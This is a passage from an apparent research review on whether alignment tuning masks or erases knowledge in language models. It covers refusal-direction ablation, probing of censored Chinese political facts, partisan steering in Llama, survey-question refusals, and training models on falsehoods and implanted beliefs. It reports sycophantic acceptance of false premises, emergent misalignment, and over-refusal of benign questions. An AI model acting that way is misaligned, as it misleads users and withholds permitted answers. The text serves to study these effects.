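| Fully tuned model | 1 | 100 |
| Version with supervised fine-tuning only | 36 | 98 |
| Base model | 95 | 8 |

The tuned model's own refusal direction controlled its refusals almost completely, while the base model's had little effect. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes this direction.

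Part of the failure may come from a poor estimate of the direction in the base model, which refused only 21 percent of harmful requests. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate only to 17 percent, so the direction barely controlled refusals even in the model it came from. But when Du and colleagues added it to the version with supervised fine-tuning only, that version refused 85 percent of harmless requests.

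The truth direction stayed the same while refusal changed, as one would expect if tuning masks facts. But the refusals in this experiment involved requests such as instructions for making explosives. Political refusals may work differently, and a steered answer does not involve a refusal.

### The same information, used differently

If tuning leaves a model's information in place, it must change how the model uses that information in an answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this by having six base models and their tuned versions judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes could separate the two kinds of text, but the models could not do so in their answers and often rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI ones.

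Laubrock measured the answers with d′, a statistic from psychology that gives the distance between the two groups' average ratings in standard deviations. Zero means that the ratings do not separate the groups, and a negative value means that they rank the groups in the wrong order. Tuning lowered d′ by an average of 0.34.

Moving the cutoff changes how many texts a model calls AI-written but not how it ranks them, so a badly placed cutoff cannot explain a reversed ranking. It did explain why the small Qwen3 model always answered YES in Villuri and colleagues' logic task.

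Tuning had the opposite effect on statements containing "not". Probes could detect whether such a statement was true with near-perfect accuracy in every model. Several base models still judged these statements poorly, and tuning corrected their answers. So a base model's wrong answers don't prove that it lacks a fact, since it can also represent something it fails to use.

To find where the change happened, Laubrock swapped hidden states between the model's versions before and after tuning. From the middle layers onward, swapping the states of the tokens after the text, which include the question, transferred the change in the answers, but swapping the states of the text did not. In earlier layers, the states of the text also contributed in some models, so tuning had partly changed how those models processed the text.

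Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled examples, all about news texts, to one model's tuning data. Its judgments of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but its judgments of chat messages reversed. Probe results for the texts changed little. A small amount of training can therefore change a model's answers without much changing the information behind them. This fits Naseh and colleagues' finding that 30 stock answers about Taiwan were enough to spread R1's censorship.

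Laubrock chose authorship partly because the input text contains everything the model needs. An account of 1989 has to come from the model's weights, and this experiment did not test whether such knowledge survives tuning.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* comes closer, because the models had to recall an answer while the user's opinion pulled them towards a different one. The attention heads that retrieve answers worked almost the same way before and after tuning. Another group of heads, in earlier layers, carries the user's opinion. The average effect of the ten strongest of these more than doubled, from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116 in the tuned model.

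Political censorship could develop the same way. A base model trained on both official statements and foreign reports already contains both accounts, and tuning may only need to strengthen the official one. No one has yet checked this by tracing the two accounts through the base and tuned versions of a Chinese model.

### Answers that tuned models refuse to give

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied a kind of information that tuning does suppress. They tested Yi-6B, a model by the Chinese company 01.AI, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They used probes to try to predict numerical answers that the tuned models normally refuse to give.

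| Subjects | Number | Examples of questions | Transfer of probes from base to tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 222 | Average IQ, level of corruption | Good on many questions |
| Occupations | 939 | Share of women, share who regularly lie at work | Good on many questions |
| Political figures | 2,282 | Share of statements that are lies, number of children | Often weak |
| Invented people | 1,000 | Income, daily step count | Often weak |

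For each subject, the model's only input was a neutral sentence such as "This document describes France". The probe used the hidden state of the last token to predict the number the model would give when it did answer. Since the sentence does not mention IQ or corruption, any relevant information must come from what the model associates with France.

For the average IQ of a country, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the tuned model's answers was above 0.8 in all three models. For occupations, the larger Gemma model had correlations of around 0.7 on most questions and above 0.9 on some. The smaller Gemma model and Yi had lower correlations, many of them around 0.6. A correlation of 0.7 means that the predictions account for about half of the variation in the answers.

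These figures are probably somewhat too high. Shrivastava and Holtzman tried every layer and reported the one that did best on the test data, so its score could be partly due to chance.

### Probes trained on the base models

Shrivastava and Holtzman then trained probes on the base versions, which answer such questions directly. They applied each probe to the tuned version's hidden states and compared the probe's predictions with the tuned version's answers. For countries and many questions about occupations, the probe trained on the base version did about as well as one trained on the tuned version. They conclude that tuning suppresses the expression of this information without eliminating it.

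The probe may have been trained and tested on the same countries. Shrivastava and Holtzman describe the tuned model's answers as, in effect, the held-out data, which suggests that the probe had learned from the base model's answers about each country. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise 222 numbers, much as Frank's probes fitted shuffled labels. If the hidden state for France is similar in both versions of the model, the probe would give its memorised number for France when tested on the tuned model.

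In that case, a high correlation would show mainly that the two versions give similar answers. A penalty on large weights makes memorisation less likely, but a clearer test would be to train the probe on half the countries in the base model and evaluate it on the other half in the tuned model.

The probes may also detect something broader than the attribute in the question. A country's wealth is related to its infant mortality, life expectancy and corruption, so a hidden state that represents wealth could help predict all three. A probe for corruption would therefore need to predict corruption better than a probe trained on wealth does to show that the model represents corruption separately.

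To see whether the models use the information elsewhere, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked them to compare pairs, such as which of two occupations has a higher average IQ. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each type of subject and turned the choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(A ranks above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model should choose A about 73 percent of the time. In the larger Gemma model, the ranking of occupations by these scores correlated above 0.7 with the probe's ranking for both IQ and the share of women. The same information therefore appears to influence more than one kind of answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman did not test whether altering the probe's direction changed the choices, so they did not establish that the model uses that direction.

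The example about the share of women in an occupation is also weak evidence of suppression, because the larger Gemma model refused only 10 percent of such questions. It refused 80 percent of the questions about IQ, and the average refusal rate across all questions and models was 63 percent.

### Retained beliefs and retained facts

Many of the numbers in this study are stereotypes. There is no reliable figure for the attractiveness of a country, and a model's estimate of the average IQ of cleaners or lawyers mostly reflects prejudices in its training text. Shrivastava and Holtzman say they neither have nor endorse true values for these questions.

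Even for questions with factual answers, such as a country's population, the probes' only target was the model's own answer, so predicting a wrong number would count as a success. A probe could also succeed by recovering an official falsehood about 1989. The study therefore provides evidence that tuned models retain information, but not that this information is true.

The weak results for political figures do not show that tuning removed knowledge either. The models had probably never learned how much money most world leaders inherited or how fast they can run a mile, and may have made up a number. In many of these cases, a probe trained on the tuned model also performed poorly. Testing for removal would require questions that the base model can answer correctly, such as which leader a court convicted or which opponent the police arrested.

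### Qwen 3.5 before and after tuning

*What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, a May 2026 blog post by the user s314, applied this comparison to censored topics in Chinese politics. The base version of Qwen 3.5 completed text about these topics accurately, so its pretraining had included the facts. In the tuned version, s314 traced the censorship to three directions in the hidden states and looked for the layers that compute them.

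The accurate completions address a gap in Frank's work, which found steered answers in tuned Qwen3.5 models but did not test the base models' knowledge. They differ from Sanchez's results for the base version of Qwen3-8B, which gave official falsehoods a higher probability than the truth for most of the sharply worded facts. The two results are compatible, because a model can write an accurate passage even if it gives a particular true sentence a low probability.

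When s314 altered the tuned model too strongly, it produced denial or propaganda instead of facts. According to the post, the model "falls into a different trained template". Tuning can teach a model several responses to a question about Tiananmen, including refusing to discuss it, denying that anything happened and repeating the official account. A moderate change to the hidden states may weaken the refusal enough for the model to state the facts. A stronger change can push them so far that another trained response becomes the most probable.

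After Frank altered Qwen3-8B, it described Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, so it may no longer have identified the subject correctly. By contrast, a model that denies the killings still responds to the right subject, but in a way it learned during tuning.

Because of this effect, a researcher who tried only one strong intervention would see a fluent denial and might wrongly conclude that tuning had erased the facts rather than masked them. Increasing the intervention's strength in small steps reduces this risk.

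This is a blog study by one person, s314, who used language models to turn the raw results into text. The accurate completions are the easiest part for others to check because they need only the base model and a set of prompts. The three directions need independent replication, preferably with new prompts and with random directions as controls.

### Scoring the same political facts twice

All of these comparisons found that information survives tuning, even when the answers change. But none scored the same list of political facts in both versions of a model. Du and colleagues scored the same facts before and after tuning, but the facts were uncontroversial. Shrivastava and Holtzman studied answers that models refused to give, but did not check whether those answers were true. Accurate completions from a base model do not show how many of the same facts its tuned version retains.

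Haselhorst and colleagues gave political prompts to both versions of Qwen2.5-7B but measured only how far apart the two versions' hidden states were. That distance also varies between companies' models. In an older DeepSeek model of similar size, the distance for sensitive Chinese topics was only 0.85 or 1.76 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, depending on the measure, compared with more than four in Qwen2.5-7B.

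Sanchez's 31 facts, which cover eight subjects, could provide the missing comparison if each fact appeared in every framing. Currently, the neutral and provocative sentences about Tiananmen cover different facts. The neutral one is about the government deploying military forces against protesters, while the provocative one is about China censoring discussion of the massacre today.

A drop in the log-probability margin after tuning would not be enough to show suppression, since tuning can change the probabilities of all kinds of sentences. The political facts therefore need controls, such as similar facts about the Kent State shootings. The relevant quantity is the extra drop for the political facts:

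extra drop = (political margin before − after) − (control margin before − after)

Suppose the average political margin falls from +12 to +3 and the average control margin from +11 to +9. The political margin has fallen by 9 and the control margin by 2, so the extra drop is 7. Tuning would then have made the true political statements less probable relative to their false versions, by more than its general effect on such sentences would explain.

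Even a large extra drop could be masking, so researchers would still have to try elicitation and truth probes on the tuned model for each fact that only the base model ranks correctly. They could also copy the base model's hidden states into the tuned model, as Du and colleagues did. If the tuned model accepted the true sentence only with the copied states, it could still use the fact but might no longer be able to retrieve it. Qwen3-8B would be a practical starting point because Sanchez has already measured margins for its base version and Frank has shown that the tuned version refuses questions about Tiananmen.

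## Beyond China: party politics and sensitive survey questions

Chinese law gives companies such as Alibaba a reason to hide political facts. American companies have no comparable legal duty, and the leading Western models in Frank's 46-model screen censored Chinese subjects about as often as similar subjects elsewhere. If American models also represent political content that they don't express, finding such content in a model is not enough to show state censorship.

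### A partisan direction in Llama

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment tuning. The tuning used supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation but no reinforcement learning. The base model often completed political sentences in a partisan voice. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, would be "a disaster for the American people". The tuned model called abortion access a complex topic and listed arguments on both sides, and it explained Medicare for All without judging it.

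The base model leaned left on one subject and right on the other, so it had no consistent set of opinions for tuning to hide. It continues a sentence the way a likely author would. Tuning could still have hidden the model's ability to write like a supporter of either party, which requires information about how the parties differ.

To look for that information, Tam used a direction from an earlier study. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the tuned model and trained a probe at each of its 32 layers to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. The probes' AUROC was at most 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and peaked at 0.945. Tam chose layer 18, where the cross-validated AUROC was 0.935, because the direction was stable there and enough layers followed for a change at that layer to affect the generated text.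 The simple difference between the two parties' average hidden states, the kind of direction Frank used, had an AUROC of only 0.715.

When Tam asked the model which party had posted a tweet, it was right 64.4 percent of the time, a figure that can't be compared directly with an AUROC. The parties' average scores at layer 18 were 1.94 standard deviations apart, so if the scores follow two normal curves of equal width, the best cutoff would classify about 83 percent of tweets correctly. The probe also had the advantage of learning from labelled tweets, while the model received no examples. If tweets by the same politicians appeared in both training and test data, the probe could also have learned individual writing habits.

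### Narrower scores after tuning

For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave the base and tuned models 84 unfinished sentences about contested policies, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. Each sentence's partisan score measures how far its hidden state lies along the direction, and positive scores are on the Republican side. The table includes the congressional tweets for comparison.

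| Text | Average score | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 sentences, base model | 0.101 | 0.235 | −0.500 to 1.253 |
| 84 sentences, tuned model | 0.169 | 0.070 | −0.011 to 0.388 |
| Democratic tweets, tuned model | −0.086 | 0.073 | |
| Republican tweets, tuned model | 0.080 | 0.097 | |

The tuned model's standard deviation is 70 percent lower than the base model's. One sentence, about the conservative Heritage Foundation, accounts for more than a quarter of the base model's variance. Without that sentence, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, still nearly three times the tuned model's.

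Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan direction in place and compressed the signal along it. Showing that the direction stayed in place would require a probe trained on the base model, like the ones Du and colleagues used for truth. Tam trained the partisan probe only on the tuned model, and acknowledges that the base model's scores on it may not measure partisanship.

Even in the tuned model, the scores are hard to interpret as partisanship. The average sentence scored twice as high as the average Republican tweet, although the answers were neutral. Tam attributes about two-thirds of that average to a constant derived from the congressional tweets. About a fifth comes from a signal for formal text with numbered points and citations, a style more common in the Republicans' tweets. A direction that separates the parties well on tweets can therefore partly measure formatting in other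 text.

The prompt format could also explain some of the compression. The tuned model's answers look like chat replies, while the base model continued the sentences. If Tam used the chat format only for the tuned model and read the hidden state at the last token, all 84 of that model's prompts ended with the same marker, which alone would make its hidden states more alike. Running both models on plain text would show how much of the compression remains.

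### Five silent features

Tam then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions *features* and infer what each one represents from the texts that activate it most.

Tam's autoencoder learned 32,768 features from the congressional tweets and uses 64 of them for each hidden state. Across the 84 sentences, 706 different features were active in the base model and only 244 in the tuned model. On average, the two models shared only 18 of the 64 active features for a given sentence.

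Tam read the 30 tweets that activated each feature most strongly and identified five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or support for progressive legislation. In the tuned model, all five were inactive on every sentence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tuning leaves partisan structure intact. Tam argues that the features are still there and have only lost their influence on the text. But the features belong to the autoencoder, which Tam applied unchanged to both versions of Llama, so they would still be there whatever tuning had done to the model.

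The inactive features are also weak evidence of removal, because they were rarely active in the base model. Tam reports that the anti-Biden feature responded to the Heritage Foundation sentence and that a social-justice feature responded to six sentences, three of which were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

The tweets are better evidence that the tuned model retains the information. Its hidden states separate Republican from Democratic tweets, so it must still represent much of what distinguishes them. The five features show only that this political content was not active at the end of 84 short, unfinished sentences.

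### Steering the tuned model

Tam also tested whether the features affect the text the models generate. For 12 sentences, Tam shifted the hidden states along two political features, three writing-style features and the full partisan direction. When Tam added the anti-Biden feature at the highest strength, the base model produced text calling federal diversity programmes "a joke", whereas the tuned model produced a description of what the programmes are designed to do. Tam concludes that tuning stopped the partisan representation from affecting the text.

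Of the published examples, only the anti-Biden feature clearly changed the base model's position. The base model called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and praised diversity programmes whether or not it was steered with the feature for progressive advocacy.

Tam also points out that each push moved the partisan score by the same amount in both versions, and takes this as a sign that the tuned model's representations still respond. But the shift follows from arithmetic:

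shift = α(d·w)

Here α is the strength of the push, d is the feature's direction and w is the partisan direction. The formula does not depend on Llama, so the shift would be the same in a model with random weights.

*The Amplifying Mirror* shows that the full partisan direction can still change what the tuned model writes, which contradicts the idea of a severed path. On 150 prompts, Tam pushed the tuned model's hidden states along this direction by 15 to 30 percent of the states' length. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective" when pushed to the left, and predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right.

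The single features were a weaker test of that path. At the same α, the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score only 12 percent as far as the full direction did. Both sets of results are consistent with tuning having made partisan text much less likely without disconnecting the information behind it.

The full direction did not give precise control over the model's politics. When Tam steered the model to the right, it called adding judges to the Supreme Court "a power grab by Trump" and then argued that a larger court would be constitutional. It also attributed statements to Barack Obama and other real politicians that Tam could not trace to them. Steered text is therefore poor evidence of what a model knows.

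Neither study tested whether the tuned Llama withholds facts. In its passage on abortion, the base model wrote that 87 percent of US counties have no abortion provider. Asking the tuned model about that figure directly would show whether it withholds the figure or leaves it out of a balanced summary.

### Survey questions for 16 countries

Surveys record how people in a country answer questions about values, even though these questions have no correct answer. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) used 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index to test 26 models on 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 47 questions as benign, such as how important family is, and 29 as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, violence, gender roles and religious tolerance.

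Tuned models prompted to imagine being a citizen of the country refused 23.9 percent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 percent of the benign ones. The difference reached 37.6 percentage points for ALLaM-7B, a model specialised in Arabic. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones, so tuning does not always produce this difference.

Human reviewers checked 500 responses that a small language model had labeled as refusals and found that 136 contained an answer, often a number after a disclaimer. When Zahraei and colleagues corrected for such errors in a later version of the study, the average difference for all 26 models, including base and partly tuned ones, fell only from 7.3 to 6.2 points.

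### Refusals by tuning stage

The American research institute Ai2 publishes its OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models at several stages of tuning, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the refusals appeared. They also scored how close each answer was to the survey average:

accuracy = 1 − |answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option)

If the survey average is 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, its accuracy is 0.67. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on sensitive questions.

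| Stage | Refused, average of five prompt types | Refused, role-play in English | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 3.4% | 0.477 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 12.7% | 0.599 |
| Preference optimisation | 18.6% | 42.9% | 0.670 |
| Final model | 35.7% | 78.7% | 0.667 |

The average refusal rate rises only from supervised fine-tuning onwards. Many of the base model's refusals were probably failures to give a usable answer, since it had not been trained to answer questions. The labels are also inconsistent, because the later version of the study describes the first column of refusals as role-play in English. In both OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, the difference in refusals between sensitive and benign questions grew from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation, and grew again in the final model.

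Between preference optimisation and the final OLMo model, refusals almost doubled while accuracy stayed the same. Masking would produce this pattern, but accuracy might also have held steady because the model refused questions it would have answered badly. Zahraei and colleagues checked this for the smaller OLMo 3 by using only questions it answered at every stage. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference optimisation.

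### Estimating the answer behind a refusal

Zahraei and colleagues used the token probabilities at the start of each refusal to estimate what the model would have answered. They kept only the probabilities of the numbers on the answer scale, rescaled them to add up to one, and calculated the average answer.

For example, suppose the model gives options 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.006 and 0.001, and gives nearly all the rest to words such as "I". Rescaling turns these into 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the average answer is 2.7. If the survey average is 3.0, the accuracy is 0.90.

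In the role-play prompts, this method gave an average accuracy of 0.718 for the sensitive questions that models refused, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the models hold accurate information about people's values and that tuning stops them from expressing it. But the difference is small, about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 10.

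The comparison also favours the refusals, because an average of several options tends to be closer to a survey average than a single whole-number answer is. Suppose the survey average is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a model is evenly split between 1 and 5. Either answer would have an accuracy of 0.5, but their average would have an accuracy of 1.

Zahraei and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using averages for both the refused and the answered cases of the same question. The refusals were still more accurate by 0.025 on the 29 sensitive questions, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 40. The difference disappeared on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions.

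The method is also sensitive to how the options are labelled. Reversing the labels for one Tulu 3 model changed per-question accuracy by 0.147 on average, almost six times the difference between refused and answered cases. Zahraei and colleagues therefore interpret the scores only as averages over many questions.

A more direct test of knowledge is whether the hidden answers fit the country in the prompt better than they fit other countries. In most models, this happened at or only slightly above the rate expected by chance. The models may therefore contain rough information about opinion in the region but little about each country.

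### Withheld answers and wrong answers

Zahraei and colleagues distinguish suppression, in which a model refuses to answer although its internal probabilities match the survey, from representational bias, in which it answers freely but does not match the survey.

A Tulu 3 model, told to imagine being Qatari, refused to answer a survey question about whether it would support a woman as president or prime minister. Asked how an average Qatari would respond, it answered 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, matching the survey average of 2.0. The prompt contained no survey results, but a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. All the published examples of this kind are also close matches, so they may have been selected for accuracy.

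Misrepresentation was most common on gender equality. One survey question was whether it is a problem if women earn more than their husbands, and the average answer in Lebanon was 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that readily answered 5 when role-playing a Lebanese citizen would misrepresent opinion there, with an accuracy of 0.53. Two models refused to answer in the role-play but answered 3 when asked about the average Lebanese person. The same question can therefore lead to suppression in one model and misrepresentation in another.

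The researchers sorted the 29 sensitive questions by refusal rate and by the accuracy of the answers models gave. They classed 11 questions as suppression because these had refusal rates of at least 30 percent and accuracy of at least 0.60. They classed nine with lower values on both measures as misrepresentation. The table shows averages by subject.

| Subject | Questions | Refused | Accuracy when answered |
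|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |
| Other | 4 | 35% | 0.79 |

Zahraei and colleagues present LGBTQ+ questions as the typical case of suppression and gender equality as the typical case of misrepresentation, but the models were equally inaccurate on both topics when they answered. The models seem to both suppress and misrepresent answers to LGBTQ+ questions, and removing the refusals would often reveal a wrong answer.

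Changing the prompt provides better evidence that some accurate answers were withheld. Asking about an average citizen instead of using role-play lowered refusals of sensitive questions from 24.1 to 17.6 percent. With role-play, the probabilities behind refusals had matched the surveys better than those behind answers, but with the new wording they matched less well, as one would expect if it mainly elicited accurate answers that had been withheld.

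Another experiment used cases in which a Tulu 3 model answered a question for one country but refused it for another. Copying hidden states from the answered case into the refused one produced an answer in 42 of 48 pairs. Copying in the other direction caused a refusal in only seven. Copying hidden states can therefore switch off a refusal, but the experiment does not show that the resulting answers were accurate.

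A test of the model's refusal direction is less convincing. Removing that direction at layer 17 eliminated all refusals on 20 test items, but removing random directions eliminated 88 percent of them.

Zahraei and colleagues also trained probes to predict differences between countries. The probes had some success in early layers, but in late layers they did worse than always guessing the average. The researchers take this as a sign that tuning may partly erase the information as well as mask it. But they probed only tuned models, so the pattern could already exist before tuning.

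### Known facts and false premises

A model can also repeat a falsehood because the question assumes it. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) tested this with questions in German about the positions of four German parties in the 2024 European election. The positions came from Wahl-O-Mat, an official tool that helps voters compare parties.

The far-right party AfD, for example, supports permanent border controls between EU countries. A direct question asks whether the AfD supports them, while a loaded question asks whether voters resented that the AfD does *not* support them. Llama 3 8B accepted the loaded question's false premise, replying that there were signs that many voters were angry about this.

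The researchers asked 294 direct and 882 loaded questions, three times each. Human annotators judged whether each answer to a loaded question accepted or rejected its false premise.

| Model | Direct questions answered correctly | False premise accepted | Unclear | False premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.6% | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |
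| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |

Some of these failures reflect missing knowledge. To exclude those, Lachenmaier and colleagues looked at positions for which a model gave six correct direct answers, three to a true version of the claim and three to a false one. A model that always said yes would get only three right. GPT-4o rejected the false premise all three times on only 53 percent of the loaded questions about positions it knew by this standard. It accepted the premise all three times on 8 percent and gave mixed or unclear answers on the rest.

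Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other. GPT-4o's answers to direct questions support this, since 89.5 percent were correct when the right answer was yes, but only 63.6 percent when it was no. The study did not include base models, so it can't show whether this tendency comes from pretraining or tuning. All three models date from spring 2024, and newer ones may reject false premises more often.

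GPT-4o also appeared to be politically biased, in large part because it had more knowledge of some parties' positions than others. It rejected 60.5 percent of false premises about the AfD and only 26 percent of those about the centre-left SPD. When Lachenmaier and colleagues counted only positions that GPT-4o had good knowledge of, it consistently rejected the false premise on 57 percent of questions about the AfD and 50 percent of those about the SPD.

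### Controls for claims of censorship

A company's safety training can cause refusals without any state involvement, and a model's tendency to agree with users can make it repeat a falsehood. Both could also happen in Chinese models. Treating similar events differently suggests censorship, as when Qwen3.5 gave steered answers about Tiananmen but wrote neutrally about the Kent State shootings.

Tests that use false premises need the same kind of control. A researcher could ask a Chinese model whether people resented the fact that soldiers fed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and then ask the same question about Kent State in 1970. The researcher would first have to use elicitation to confirm that the model knows about both shootings. Suppose the model then accepted 70 percent of false premises about China and 40 percent of similar ones about other countries. Its general tendency to agree could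 explain the 40 percent, so only the extra 30 percentage points would be possible evidence of censorship.

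## Models trained to assert falsehoods or to lose facts

Outsiders do not know exactly what Alibaba or DeepSeek trained their models to output about 1989, or how much knowledge of the subject each model had before tuning. Researchers can avoid both problems by doing the training themselves. They choose a fact already stored in a model, train the model to deny it, and measure how much of the original knowledge is left. Most of these experiments use facts that no government censors, so they show how training can affect a model's knowledge rather than what Chinese companies have done.

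### Teaching a model that Britain stayed in the EU

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) taught falsehoods to Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. They began with 20 facts, mostly about recent events, and used a truth probe to check which ones the model already held. For 12 facts, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.75. For the other eight, all about events after the model's training data ended, it scored 0.4 or less. The researchers dropped those eight because a model can't retain a fact it never had.

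One of the 12 was the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum. The researchers wrote 120 questions whose answers depend on it, such as whether a phone plan's EU roaming covers a trip from London to Paris. The model then answered them under one of three instructions:

- The *true* version described the actual result and told the model that it was certain of it.
- The *instructed-false* version told the model to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won by 52 to 48 percent, and never to admit that this was false.
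- The *immersive-false* version described a world in which Britain had stayed, with the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues deleted the instructions and trained a copy of the model on each set of questions and answers. They describe the true and instructed-false sets as differing only in the claim. But the published instructions call for confident knowledge in one set and deliberate error in the other, so the answers may also differ in tone.

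### What surviving belief measures

To see what was left of each fact, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran true and false statements about it through the model and scored them with the truth probe:

margin = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

They call the margin after training the *surviving belief* in the true fact. The figures in this table are invented, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

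| Model | True statements | False statements | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.8 | −0.6 | 3.0 |
| After instructed-false training | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| After immersive-false training | 0.3 | 1.1 | −1.0 |

Both trained models in the example would output the claim that Britain is still in the EU. In the first model, the probe still scores the true statements higher, as one would expect if training had mostly changed the model's output. In the second, the probe now scores the false statements higher.

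Surviving belief is a ranking, so a negative value does not mean that the model has lost the true fact. The second model might still give the date of Britain's departure in response to another prompt. Measuring how much training changed the margin also requires its value before training, because a model with a margin of 1.5 could have started at 3.0 or at 1.6.

### A link to wider misbehaviour

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether harmless falsehoods have the same effect, using two sets of questions unrelated to the 12 facts. One set came from Betley and colleagues, who described emergent misalignment in 2025, and the other from work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

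Models with more surviving belief tended to give a larger share of misaligned answers, with a correlation across the facts of 0.96 on the first set of questions and 0.77 on the second. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest the misbehaviour comes from the inconsistency of asserting something the model still represents as false. General damage to the model is an unlikely cause, because scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within about one point of the original model's in the two cases they checked.

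Each correlation is based on at most 12 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.77 is wide, from about 0.35 to 0.93. The correlation of 0.96 may be based on only 11 facts, since the study later reports the same figure for the same training method with Pluto left out. The model trained on a falsehood about Pluto misbehaved more than its surviving belief predicted.

The facts also differ in how absurd their false versions are, and absurdity could raise both measures. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on answers that were wrong to five different degrees. A trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid at the mildest level and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the worst. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 percent at the mildest level to over 60 percent at the worst.

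Comparing the two false versions of the same fact removes this problem. The immersive version caused less misbehaviour than the instructed version for 11 of the 12 facts, and in most cases it pushed the margin below zero. But it also caused less misbehaviour at the same level of surviving belief, so the margin can't fully explain the difference.

The experiment on levels of wrongness also gave a result that is hard to reconcile with the correlations. After training, the models gave wrong answers in their own words but still preferred the true answer in a multiple-choice test. As the training answers became more wrong, though, the truth probe became worse at separating the trained kind of wrong answer from the truth. Misbehaviour therefore increased as the probe's separation shrank, while across the 12 facts it increased as the separation grew. The conclusion depends on which of these measures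 counts as the model's belief.

### What follows for political censorship

If the correlation applied to censorship, a model that denies the killings of 1989 while still representing them should misbehave more widely than one that has absorbed the official account. Nobody has tested this. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues leave censorship to future work and note that training a model to deflect or withhold differs from training it to contradict facts it still represents. A refusal asserts nothing false, so it may not create the same inconsistency. Companies also train their models heavily for safety, which could hide any side effects.

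Good behaviour would not show that a model had lost the truth about 1989 either, because many other parts of its training affect how it behaves.

The measurement is easier to apply here than the correlation. Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model to censor Taiwan with 30 stock answers, so they controlled the training data and had the original model. Scoring statements about Taiwan with both versions would show whether the training changed the margin between true and false statements or only the model's replies.

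### Falsehoods that models come to represent as true

Training a model on thousands of documents can implant a falsehood much more deeply than an instruction can. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated a falsehood as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One falsehood was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

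The researchers tested whether the model used the falsehood in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept to the falsehood under pressure. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. In another, a second model argued against the falsehood for four turns. For most kinds of fact, the model kept to the falsehood in both tests, and its hidden states for the falsehood resembled those for genuine knowledge. Under the same pressure, models often abandoned falsehoods that the researchers supplied only in a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that even models specially trained to accept facts from a prompt abandon them under pressure more easily than models trained on documents.

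The model adopted implausible claims less fully. After training on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems but could still identify it as the error when asked to criticise a text.

An official account of 1989 repeated in news reports and textbooks is more like these documents than like trained refusals. It also doesn't contradict any basic law of nature, so a model could come to represent it as true in the same way.

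### Role-play and harmful advice

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared several kinds of training in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and for each character wrote 120 false statements the character would have believed. One of Darwin's statements is that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light.

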